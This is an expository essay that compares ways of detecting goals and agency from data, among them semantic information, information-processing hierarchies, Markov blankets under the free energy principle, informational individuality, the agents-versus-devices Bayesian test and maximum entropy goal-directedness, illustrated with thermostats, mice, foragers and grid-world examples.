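The next step is to scramble the correlation between the system and its environment. A full scramble replaces the joint starting distribution with the product of its marginals, as in Rovelli's definition. The resulting fall in V is the value of the information. A partial scramble also keeps the marginals the same, but it groups some states of the environment together so that the system's state no longer depends on which member of a group is present. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that a scramble can preserve while leaving V unchanged.

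Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculated semantic information for a simulated agent in a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it can reach food in any of the three central places without moving. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. These possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which give an entropy of 1.37 bits. About 59% of the agent's information is therefore semantic, and the rest makes no difference to whether it survives.

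The number of bits doesn't show whether the information helps. In another version of the simulation, the agent moves away from the food, and the value of its information is negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome this result because philosophers have wanted a theory of meaning to allow for misrepresentation. But it means that a large amount of semantic information is evidence that a system is pursuing survival only if the information also has a positive value.

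Scrambling gives sensible results in several cases that caused trouble for definitions based on attractors or energy. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the next year. Moving hurricanes to other places with warm seas and cool air makes little difference over an hour, although a hurricane, like the vortex in a bathtub, depends on a constant flow of energy. The ball in a bowl has no semantic information, provided the bowls are alike, because it reaches the bottom wherever it starts. Birds that have hidden food for the winter, by contrast, do much worse in an unfamiliar forest.

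The bird's memory is an example of stored semantic information, which comes from the mutual information at the start. Observed semantic information comes from what the system picks up along the way, like a bacterium that keeps sensing nutrients as it swims. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this by transfer entropy, the information that the environment's present state gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's own present state gives:

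I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

To find the observed part, one leaves the starting distribution alone and scrambles the environment's influence at each step. The distinction between stored and observed information helps distinguish the toy that replays a mouse's path from the mouse itself. If a hidden assistant has loaded the right recording, the toy has stored information about the cheese, but unlike the mouse, it observes nothing on the way.

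Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. A program could then look for agents by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximise semantic information. They leave this search for future work. The timescale matters because scrambling a bird's memory of its food stores would not harm it within the next minute.

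### A simulated forager

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a forager that crosses a flat landscape at constant speed, burning fuel. It detects food within a distance R, turns towards it, and collects it once it is within a smaller distance r. Their viability function is the forager's expected lifetime. They scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to the direction it turned, ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, and compared the average lifetimes.

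If the error can be anything up to a fraction η of a half-turn in either direction, each detection gives the forager log₂(1/η) bits. Lifetimes stayed close to their maximum until η reached a critical value, and then fell sharply. The critical value depends only on the two distances:

η_c = arcsin(r/R) / π

Beyond this threshold, the forager can miss food at the edge of its range. For example, if it detects food at twice the distance at which it can collect it, η_c is 1/6. The forager can then be off by up to 30 degrees and still reach the food, and it needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, per detection. A perfect sensor would supply infinitely many bits, since it would specify the direction exactly. The threshold was the same for six speeds and four search strategies, including random walks.

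Lifetimes fall very slightly even before the threshold, because a small error makes the forager's path to the food a little longer. For an accurate sensor, each extra bit cuts this extra distance to about a quarter of its previous value, but no finite number of bits removes it. A scramble that leaves viability exactly unchanged would therefore have to preserve all of the perfect sensor's infinite information. The 2.6 bits are the amount needed to keep viability near its maximum, so anyone who reports such a figure has to decide how much loss of viability to ignore.

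Information also matters less where food is easy to find. Sowinski and colleagues calculate that above a certain speed, the forager runs into enough food by chance to live almost indefinitely, even with a useless sensor. They describe viability as coming from the system's own dynamics, unlike a utility function that somebody assigns from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more carefully say that the scientist chooses the viability function, although it may in principle be possible to derive one from the dynamics. Using a forager's lifetime as the viability function is also a choice, though an obvious one.

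### What happens without the correlation

Touchette and Lloyd compare a controller's performance with the best it could do without a reading. Rovelli, like Kolchinsky and Wolpert, compares an organism's prospects with and without a correlation. Each theory combines a correlation with a counterfactual about removing it, which the correlation alone doesn't determine. For example, Rovelli's bacterium can have the same p(x, y) in a shortage, where M is 0.4, as in a time of plenty, where M is zero.

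A record that includes deaths as well as directions contains more. The probability of death without the correlation is

P̃ = Σ p(x) p(y) P(death | x, y)

The hungry bacteria swim the wrong way 10% of the time, so a long record shows how often doing so is fatal. An observer could use that record to calculate P̃ without scrambling anything. This works only if nothing else connects swimming the wrong way with death. If an illness both disorients bacteria and kills them, the calculation will exaggerate the value of swimming the right way. The method also fails for bacteria that never swim the wrong way, because the record can't show what would happen if they did. In a simulation, researchers avoid both problems because they know the rules and can run any case.

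### Ends other than survival

A thermostat has a set point, but nothing that corresponds to survival. If someone disconnects its sensor, the room may freeze or overheat, but the thermostat itself is undamaged. If the system is the thermostat and the viability function is negative entropy, the thermostat's information about the room contributes about as little to its viability as a rock's information about its field does.

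If the system is the whole house, its negative entropy falls when the sensor fails, because the temperature becomes less predictable. But negative entropy is high for any steady temperature, so it can't distinguish a set point of 20 degrees from one of 12. It also falls when the owner of a working thermostat keeps turning the dial, because the room temperature then varies over a wide range.

A homing torpedo is a worse problem for the survival test. It uses information about a ship to reach a collision that destroys the torpedo, so scrambling that information would help it last longer. The test therefore treats the torpedo like a bacterium that swims away from food, as a system that uses information to its own detriment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their choice of survival by saying that a system almost always has to exist in order to achieve anything else. The torpedo does have to exist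 until it hits the ship, but its information about the ship does nothing to keep it in existence until then.

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, also uses scrambling but does not measure its effect by viability. He points out that scrambling the Buddha's early inspirations might have changed history enormously without changing how long the Buddha lived or whether he had descendants. Bartlett therefore compares the probabilities of all possible later states of the world with and without the scramble. He measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and divides the result by the number of bits scrambled.

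By this measure, a thermostat's information counts because scrambling it changes the temperature of the room. But much information that serves no end also counts. Scrambling the positions of billiard balls relative to one another in the middle of a shot would change where they come to rest, though nobody thinks the balls have a goal. The measure also barely reflects the size of an effect. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, and it reaches that value whenever the two sets of possible futures don't overlap. A sensor failure that reliably left the room half a degree warmer could therefore score as high as one that reliably burned down the house.

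*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to information that a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence. For a thermostat, one could replace viability with the chance that the room is within half a degree of 20. Semantic information would then be the least information about the room that preserves this chance. This definition also covers the torpedo, but one must specify the goal first. Kolchinsky and Wolpert had rejected definitions based on utility because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigns the goal, not for the system.

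An investigator who doesn't know the goal could test each temperature in turn as a possible goal. Scrambling the sensor's information would greatly reduce the time the room spends near 20 degrees, and might well increase the time it spends near 12. That would be good evidence that the set point is 20. But the same information keeps the pipes from freezing and the goldfish alive, so scrambling it would harm those outcomes too. The method can find ends that the information serves, but it can't separate the goal from side effects that always accompany the goal.

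### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, leave ends out of account and look at how a system transforms its input. They argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency, and distinguish three classes of system:

- Class I systems react to their present input and have no memory.
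- Class II systems have internal states that carry traces of past inputs, but they combine these with new inputs by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own past activity.

A Class III system turns its input at time t into a response R_t by a transformation T_t, and then updates the transformation: T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t). Kagan and colleagues propose that adapting in this way is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

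They illustrated the classes with simulations of a thermostatic switch, a memristor and an adaptive memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. When they drove all three with a regular wave and plotted output against input, the switch produced two straight lines, the ordinary memristor produced a loop that it retraced in every cycle, and the adaptive memristor produced a loop that gradually drifted. In a second test, with a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled to a constant value while the adaptive one's rose. An investigator could therefore look for adaptation from outside by choosing an input and recording the response.

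The treatment of thermostats is less convincing. The simulated switch changes state on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it is a timer. Kagan and colleagues also list on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. A thermostat that starts the furnace at 19.5 degrees and stops it at 20.5 does need a memory, because at 20 degrees the furnace may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

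Their adaptive memristor is also more like a thermostat than its place in the hierarchy suggests. One of its two adjustments changes a voltage at a rate proportional to the gap between a target and the recent average of the memristor's internal state. Kennaway's integrating controller uses the same rule, with the reference in place of the target. A component can therefore enter the highest class by gaining the ability to regulate its own activity roughly as a thermostat regulates temperature.

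The boundary between the upper two classes also seems to depend on how one describes the system. Kagan and colleagues place the ordinary memristor in Class II because the equations for its changing resistance stay the same, but so do the equations by which the adaptive memristor adjusts itself. If one counts the adjustable quantities as internal states, the adaptive memristor follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject accounts that make agency relative to an observer's frame of reference. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, accepts this dependence. He holds that calling something an agent partly means choosing a description that ignores the physical causes of its behavior, so a meteorite can count as an external agent for someone who studies only the surface of the Moon.

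Used as a filter, the hierarchy would exclude the replaying toy and the ball in a bowl, because neither changes its own rule. It would probably include rivers, because heavy rain makes a river cut a deeper channel, which changes how the river responds to the next storm. This doesn't refute the condition, which is only meant to be necessary, but an investigator would still need another test of whether the adaptation serves an end. Kagan and colleagues recommend using the hierarchy alongside measures such as semantic information.

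## Where the system ends when only statistics are given

Every method discussed so far requires someone to divide the variables into a system and its environment first. A stranger with the furnace log could treat the furnace, the furnace and thermostat together, or the whole house as the system. This choice can determine whether there is a goal at all, as with the replaying toy and its hidden assistant. A method that detects goals from statistics alone should therefore be able to identify the system from them too.

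### Entropy and the choice of boundary

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that the observer determines where the system ends. If a system reaches a few final states from many initial ones, uncertainty about its state falls, and so does its entropy. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the whole universe never lead to the same later state. The information about the system's initial state must therefore end up in variables that the observer has left out.

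Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. Someone who watches only the gas could say that it wants to shrink. But the demon has to record where each molecule was, and its memory gains the information that the gas loses, so the total entropy of the gas and the memory stays the same.

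Two bits are enough to reproduce the argument. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the memory M start at 0. A controller copies X into M, then flips X if M is 1. Both steps are reversible.

| Stage | Entropy of X | Entropy of M | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| After copying | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After flipping | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

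An observer who counts only X as the system finds that X always reaches 0. One who counts only M finds that M becomes less predictable. One who counts both finds no convergence, because the two possible starting states lead to two different final states. To repeat the process, the controller needs a blank memory, and erasing the old contents takes energy. Samengo concludes that a system which keeps reaching its goal must absorb order and get rid of disorder, so in a broad sense it needs a metabolism, even if it isn't alive.

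She also concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers, but the result's dependence on a boundary doesn't by itself show this. A parcel's weight depends on whether one includes the wrapping, but it is a matter of fact once someone has decided what to weigh. Similarly, anyone who chooses X will find that its entropy falls by one bit.

Samengo is more persuasive about boundaries that people choose after the event. She points out that we define a plant as the stuff that grows every spring, leaving out the dirt on the ground in autumn, and a species as what survived, leaving out the corpses. With enough variables to choose from, an observer who already knows the outcome can nearly always find some that converged. Evidence of convergence is therefore much stronger if the observer draws the boundary without looking at the result.

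Her criterion is also very broad. She holds that any fall in entropy lets someone ascribe a goal, even when the system is a freezing pond. She adds that observers don't bother to do so when the source of order is obvious, but that is a claim about which descriptions are useful.

### Markov blankets

The most ambitious attempt to draw the line statistically is the free energy principle, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, define a thing by its Markov blanket. Divide all the variables into internal states μ, external states η and blanket states b. Then b is a Markov blanket if μ and η are conditionally independent given b:

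p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b)

The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. In the example of a bacterium, Friston and colleagues treat the cell's surface as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active.

The theory also assumes a steady state, in which the system keeps moving but the probability of finding it in each state no longer changes.

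Three rooms in a row show how such a system can appear to have beliefs and goals. Let η, b and μ be the deviations from 20 degrees of an outer room, a corridor and an inner room. The two end rooms exchange heat with the corridor and with surroundings at 20 degrees. All three also gain and lose small, random amounts of heat:

dη/dt = b − 2η + noise

db/dt = η + μ − 2b + noise

dμ/dt = b − 2μ + noise

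If the noise is independent and equally strong in each room, then in suitable units the steady state is

p(η, b, μ) ∝ exp[−(η² + b² + μ² − ηb − bμ)]

No term contains both η and μ, so the corridor is a Markov blanket. When the corridor is at b, the inner and outer rooms both have an average deviation of b/2. An observer could therefore treat the inner room's average deviation as an estimate of the outer room's. Friston and colleagues generalise this. Each blanket state has an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, so they let the average internal state represent that distribution. They interpret changes in the average internal state as belief updating.

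The apparent goals come from surprisal, −ln p, which is high for improbable states. Without noise, the inner room's temperature changes at the rate b − 2μ, which equals minus the slope of the surprisal with respect to μ, so the room drifts towards more probable temperatures. The theory is named after variational free energy, which is surprisal plus a term for how far the encoded belief is from the true distribution. According to the theory, internal and active states tend on average to reduce this free energy. Friston and colleagues therefore speak of goal states that the steady-state distribution encodes, and say that anything that exists actively seeks evidence for its own existence.

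Heat is just flowing from warmer places to cooler ones, but on this reading the inner room has beliefs about the outer room and aims at 20 degrees.

### Two definitions of a blanket

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that papers on the principle used two definitions of the blanket, and proved that neither implies the other. One is causal and requires that internal and external states have no direct influence on each other. The other is the statistical definition above.

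One of the counterexamples has four variables, one each for the internal, external, sensory and active states, with no direct influence between the internal and external ones. Calculated from the matrix given for it, the correlation between these two is 0.44. Knowing the sensory and active states reduces it to 0.15. Some correlation remains because the blanket's present state doesn't record its whole past. An external change can affect the internal state through the blanket, and its effect on the blanket can then fade.

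In another counterexample, the internal and external variables influence each other directly, but Biehl and colleagues tuned the strengths of these influences so that the statistical dependence cancels exactly. An observer would find a statistical boundary between variables that interact directly. Inferring a physical boundary from statistics therefore requires at least the assumption of faithfulness, which rules out such exact cancellations.

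Biehl and colleagues also criticised the step from blankets to beliefs. The original argument was that the gap between the encoded belief and the true distribution has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum and the two must be equal. But a constant gap also has zero slope, however large it is, and they constructed examples with arbitrarily large gaps.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. They wrote that it applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions, though early versions had not made this explicit. They also argued that the size of the gap doesn't matter, because only slopes affect how the system moves. This is a good answer about motion, but it doesn't make the beliefs accurate, and they admit that nothing guarantees a constant gap. If one instead stipulates that the encoded belief is the true distribution,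 the inference is exact by definition, but nobody can say how the internal states encode it.

Newer versions of the theory attach the belief to the average or most likely internal state for a given blanket state. Biehl and colleagues point out that this quantity depends only on the blanket. In the three-room example, anyone with a thermometer in the corridor can calculate b/2 without entering the inner room, and knowing the inner room's actual temperature would not improve their prediction of the outer room's. So it is hard to see why the belief should belong to the inner room rather than the corridor.

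### How many systems qualify

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) found that the theory's conditions hold in only a very narrow range of cases among the simplest suitable systems, those with linear equations, random noise and weak influences between the variables.

If influences are extremely weak, the absence of direct links between inside and outside is roughly enough for a statistical blanket. If they are slightly stronger and the same blanket state acts on both sides, the inside and outside usually remain somewhat dependent even given the blanket state. Exceptions include systems like the three rooms, where every influence has an equal influence in return, and one-way loops from external to sensory to internal to active states and back. A thermostat is roughly such a loop, running from room to sensor to switch to furnace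 and back. But Aguilera and colleagues say that loops generally lose their blankets too when the influences are stronger still, and good control needs strong feedback.

The argument also requires the absence of certain circulating flows between the groups of variables. In these linear systems, that again means that influences between groups must be equal in both directions. The three rooms meet this condition because heat passes between them equally easily in both directions. A house with a thermostat fits less well, because the furnace warms the room but the room affects the furnace only through the sensor. Living things also depend on such asymmetries.

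Aguilera and colleagues' last objection is that some versions of the theory treat the average rate of change as if it were the rate at which the average changes. The two differ here. Over all the moments when the corridor is at b, the outer room's average rate of change is b − 2(b/2), which is zero, but its average deviation, b/2, changes whenever the corridor's temperature does.

Friston and colleagues say that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They compare this to how neuroscientists average a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues reply with an analogy from evolution. Even if the members of a population maximised fitness on average, we would learn little from this about what one organism will do next, because that depends on its particular history.

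There is a related dispute about how common blankets are. Raja and colleagues argued that the principle doesn't apply to some interesting systems, because it requires a Markov blanket and they have none. The commentary *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the inference but denies that such systems lack blankets. It cites a result that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. However, the result is about "soft blankets", which allow some dependence across them. A blanket index measures how far each one is from a strict blanket, which has an index of zero.

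This reply may preserve the principle's generality, but it makes blankets less useful for finding agents. If almost every large system contains approximate blankets, finding one doesn't single out an organism. Even strict blankets can be too numerous. If the row had ten rooms instead of three, each of the eight inner rooms would be a Markov blanket separating the rooms on its left from those on its right, and the statistics would give no reason to pick one as the edge of a thing.

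### The Watt governor

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Modellers originally used a Markov blanket to identify which variables they could ignore when predicting another, and the paper objects to treating this feature of a statistical model as a real boundary between an organism and its world. The blanket depends on which variables the model includes. If nobody records the corridor's temperature, for example, the model contains nothing that separates the inner room from the outer one.

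Such a description can apply even to the Watt governor, which philosophers often cite as a device that controls something without representing anything. Its spinning arms rise as the steam engine speeds up, which closes a valve that slows the engine. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg wrote equations that describe the governor as performing inference, with a model of the engine and a valve that reduces prediction errors. They suggest that the model is only an implicit description for an observer.

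The commentary *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) responds to Bruineberg and colleagues. It accepts that one can describe the governor this way, but distinguishes something an observer can use as a model from something that has a model itself. For example, a detective can use a footprint in mud as a model of a shoe, even though the mud doesn't have a model of anything.

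Most cybernetic definitions would count the governor as goal-directed, so it is not a counterexample to a theory of goals. The three rooms pose the difficulty, because the language of inference describes them as well as it describes the governor.

Defenders of the principle accept much of this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate a ball's path but not to learn how to throw one. On this view, the principle describes what "things", in a particular technical sense, must do if they exist. The mathematics isn't falsifiable, although claims that it describes a particular class of real systems may be falsifiable.

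This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but a description that fits every "thing" can't show which things have goals. Some supporters therefore attribute full agency only to systems that model the future consequences of their own actions. That requirement may be sensible, but a Markov blanket isn't enough to determine whether a system meets it.

### Individuals that carry information forward

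Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, look for boundaries in a different way. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who want to find its living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They propose that an individual is a group of variables that carries information from its past into its future. If Sₙ and Eₙ are the states of a candidate system and its environment at step n, two of their measures are

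A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ)

nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

Autonomy, A*, is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state. Non-closure, nC, is how much the environment's state adds to that information. The visitors would start with a few variables and keep adding more as long as autonomy rises and non-closure falls.

Both conditions are necessary, because adding variables never lowers autonomy. Two unrelated stones together carry more information into the future than either does alone, so judging by autonomy alone would mean grouping them. But neither stone helps to predict the other, so adding the second doesn't reduce non-closure.

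A third measure, non-trivial informational closure, is I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) − nC. It is high when a system carries information about its environment but its own state is enough to predict what it does next. Simple systems of one bit show how the measures behave:

| The system's bit | Autonomy | Non-closure | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes and is unrelated to the environment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
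| Never changes and always equals a bit in the environment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copies a new random bit from the environment at each step | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second system scores best, but it could be one of two identical inscriptions. A room that a thermostat holds at exactly 20 degrees has an autonomy of zero, since its temperature has no entropy. Krakauer and colleagues add that an individual should have some mechanism for correcting errors, such as one that monitors internal states and keeps deviations small. This helps rule out the inscriptions, but it in effect requires a control system, which their formulas alone don't detect. They also acknowledge that they assume suitable measurements and that the choice of timescale is critical.

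*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) develops a related approach for cellular automata, grids of cells that change by a fixed local rule. Two exact copies of a pattern contain the same information, so their contents cannot distinguish them. They are separate because changing one need not affect the other. In one automaton, a square pattern q cells wide splits into four separate individuals within q steps. Doubrovinski also proves that two systems with identical recorded histories can contain different individuals. If this is the right way to count individuals, even a complete record is not always enough to draw their boundaries.

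### From a boundary to a goal

A statistical boundary would still help someone looking for goals, because it would specify which variables to treat as the system in measures such as mutual information. If the observer fixes the procedure in advance, the boundary would also prevent the kind of after-the-fact selection that Samengo describes.

But the boundary doesn't specify an outcome. The free energy principle takes the outcome to be the system's most probable state, which is often not its goal. In the house whose furnace is too small, the most probable January temperature is 17 degrees, although the thermostat is set to 20. A homing torpedo reaches its goal only once, so it has no steady state from which to identify that goal.

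Friston and colleagues also describe using the principle in reverse. An engineer specifies a desired steady state, then solves the equations for a system that approaches it. In that case the probable states really are the goal, but only because the engineer chose them.

A Markov blanket can also put the boundary in an unhelpful place. Suppose the data contain only the position of the cheese, the recording that the hidden assistant loads, and the path of the toy. The toy's path depends on the cheese only through the assistant's choice of recording, so that choice is a Markov blanket between them. Drawing the boundary there puts the toy inside the system and the cheese outside, and makes the assistant the boundary even though it is the only part that responds to the cheese's position.

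## Attributing a goal because it predicts behaviour

People who play chess against a computer usually assume it wants to win and expect it to make the move a strong player would make. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who takes the physical stance instead predicts the thing's behaviour from its physical make-up, such as the computer's circuits, and the laws of physics. Dennett held that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps them predict what it does.

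On this view, a system has a goal if attributing one to it helps predict its behaviour, so behaviour is by definition the right kind of evidence. The goal doesn't have to be the system's most probable state, as it does under the free energy principle. An observer can propose any outcome as the goal and see how well it predicts the behaviour. But how much the goal helps depends on how well the observer could have predicted the behaviour without it, and a record of behaviour doesn't contain the other ways of predicting it.

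### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. The observed system receives an input and returns an output at each step. An observer can describe it as a device by stating a rule that gives its outputs directly. To describe it as an agent, the observer states a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assumes the system mostly takes the actions that lead to high numbers.

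The observer gives every possible rule a prior weight, multiplies each weight by the probability of the recorded outputs under that rule, and adds up the results. The total, M_d, is the probability of the record if the system is a device. The same sum over goals gives M_g, the probability of the record if it is an agent. If the observer starts out thinking both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

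Three of Dennett's examples show when attributing a goal is useful. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanism "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple to describe.

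Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and they chose its paths themselves. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

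| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These verdicts seem sensible, but the sizes of the differences are less intuitive. The odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1 when it goes straight to its balloon, and nearly 100,000 to 1 when it takes almost twice as long as necessary. The wandering path provides more evidence because it is longer, even though it is a worse way to reach the goal. The odds therefore measure how sure the observer should be that the triangle has a goal, not how well it pursues one.

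The random path has a 92% chance of coming from a device only because the calculation includes no hypotheses besides agents and devices. A third hypothesis, that every move is equally likely, would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, and be favoured over the device by about 20 to 1.

Whether an object counts as an agent can also depend on which goals the observer allows. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the path scores 92.1 as an agent's and 64.5 as a device's, which gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of a device. If agents may occasionally change goals, the agent's score falls to 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Allowing changes of goal is reasonable, since people change their minds, but nothing in the path required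 the observer to do so.

The choice of devices matters just as much. Suppose a thermostat's log contains 100 readings, 50 of them taken when the room was too cold, and the furnace was on in exactly those 50. If the thermostat is an agent whose only possible goal is a room at 20 degrees, and its error rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the log has probability 1/101. If it is a device of the kind used in the grid, it has one chance of heating when the room is cold and another when it is warm, each independently equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The log then has probability 1/51 × 1/51, or 1/2,601, so the odds are about 26 to 1 that the thermostat is an agent.

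But an observer might instead assume that a device follows one of four equally likely fixed rules (always heat, never heat, heat when cold, heat when warm). One of these fits the log perfectly, so the log has probability 1/4, and the odds are about 25 to 1 that the thermostat is a device. Both assumptions are defensible, and a longer log would make the odds more extreme under each.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal prior, which covers every computable rule and gives a rule whose shortest program has ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. They say that the effect of the observer's initial bias then quickly vanishes as evidence accumulates. This is true of the predictions, but no amount of data can distinguish two descriptions that predict the same outputs. A program that contains both a goal and a method for planning is also a computable rule, so it counts as a device. Describing an agent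 as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planning method to the description, and the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed a fixed limit, whatever behaviour is observed.

One remedy is a prior that also penalises slow programs, since programs that plan are usually slow. But the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating for this, for example by doubling the penalty on complicated goals. Dennett's view doesn't determine how large that correction should be.

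### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues developed a measure that needs no prior over devices, because it compares a goal's predictions only with random guessing. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, one chooses a utility function U and works out every level of average utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, one takes the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. MEG is the accuracy with which the best of these policies predicts the system's decisions, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

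MEG = max E[ Σ (log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n)) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions D, Pa stands for the variables a decision directly depends on, and n is the number of options. π* ranges over the maximally random policies, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Take the mouse in the corridor, which goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the maximally random policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β is infinite, it always goes to the cheese. The best prediction has β = ln 2, because the chance of going towards the cheese is then 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is

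0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for one decision between two options.

A score of 0.19 nats is 0.28 bits, which is also the mutual information between the cheese's side and the mouse's direction. The two measures agree here because the example is symmetric between left and right. They differ if the cheese is on the left 80% of the time and a wheeled toy always turns left. The toy's direction never varies, so it has no mutual information with anything. Its MEG depends on the causal graph, even when the record of turns and cheese positions is the same. If the graph has an arrow from the cheese's position to the toy's decision, the toy scores 0.19 nats, the same as a mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time. If the graph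 leaves out that arrow, always turning left is the best possible policy, and the toy scores 0.69 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. They also proved that a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect, and that the score is never negative and is at most the sum of ln n over all the decisions, so a system that makes more decisions can score higher. As with mutual information, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. They note that one could give policies that do worse than chance a negative score.

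By another theorem, if the variables S carry all the statistical dependence between a system's decisions and a later outcome T, the system scores at least as high for S as for T. Suppose a thermostat affects a house's pipes only through the indoor temperature. It must then score at least as high for the temperature as for unfrozen pipes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it scores as high for the furnace's heat as for the temperature, because the weather affects both its decisions and the temperature. Since the thermostat calls for different amounts of heat in different weather, there may be no utility function over heat alone that predicts its decisions well. MEG can therefore be higher for the indoor temperature than for the heat that produces it, but it can't show that the temperature is the final goal rather than a means.

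An observer who doesn't know the utility function can calculate the maximum score over a class of them, or over every utility function that depends on certain target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, since the mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a windy grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff along the top row. They found the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares and calculated its MEG:

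| Squares in the goal region | Score with the true utility function | Score with an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They conclude that an easier task provides less evidence of a goal, since more policies do well at it. The scores fall a lot overall, but the last row doesn't fit this pattern. The scores for an unknown utility function stay high because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, which makes it look like a policy with a narrower goal. In the first row, the unknown utility function scores lower than the true one. This could not happen if the class searched included the true one and the search found the maximum. They searched with a neural network and warn that this may find only a lower bound.

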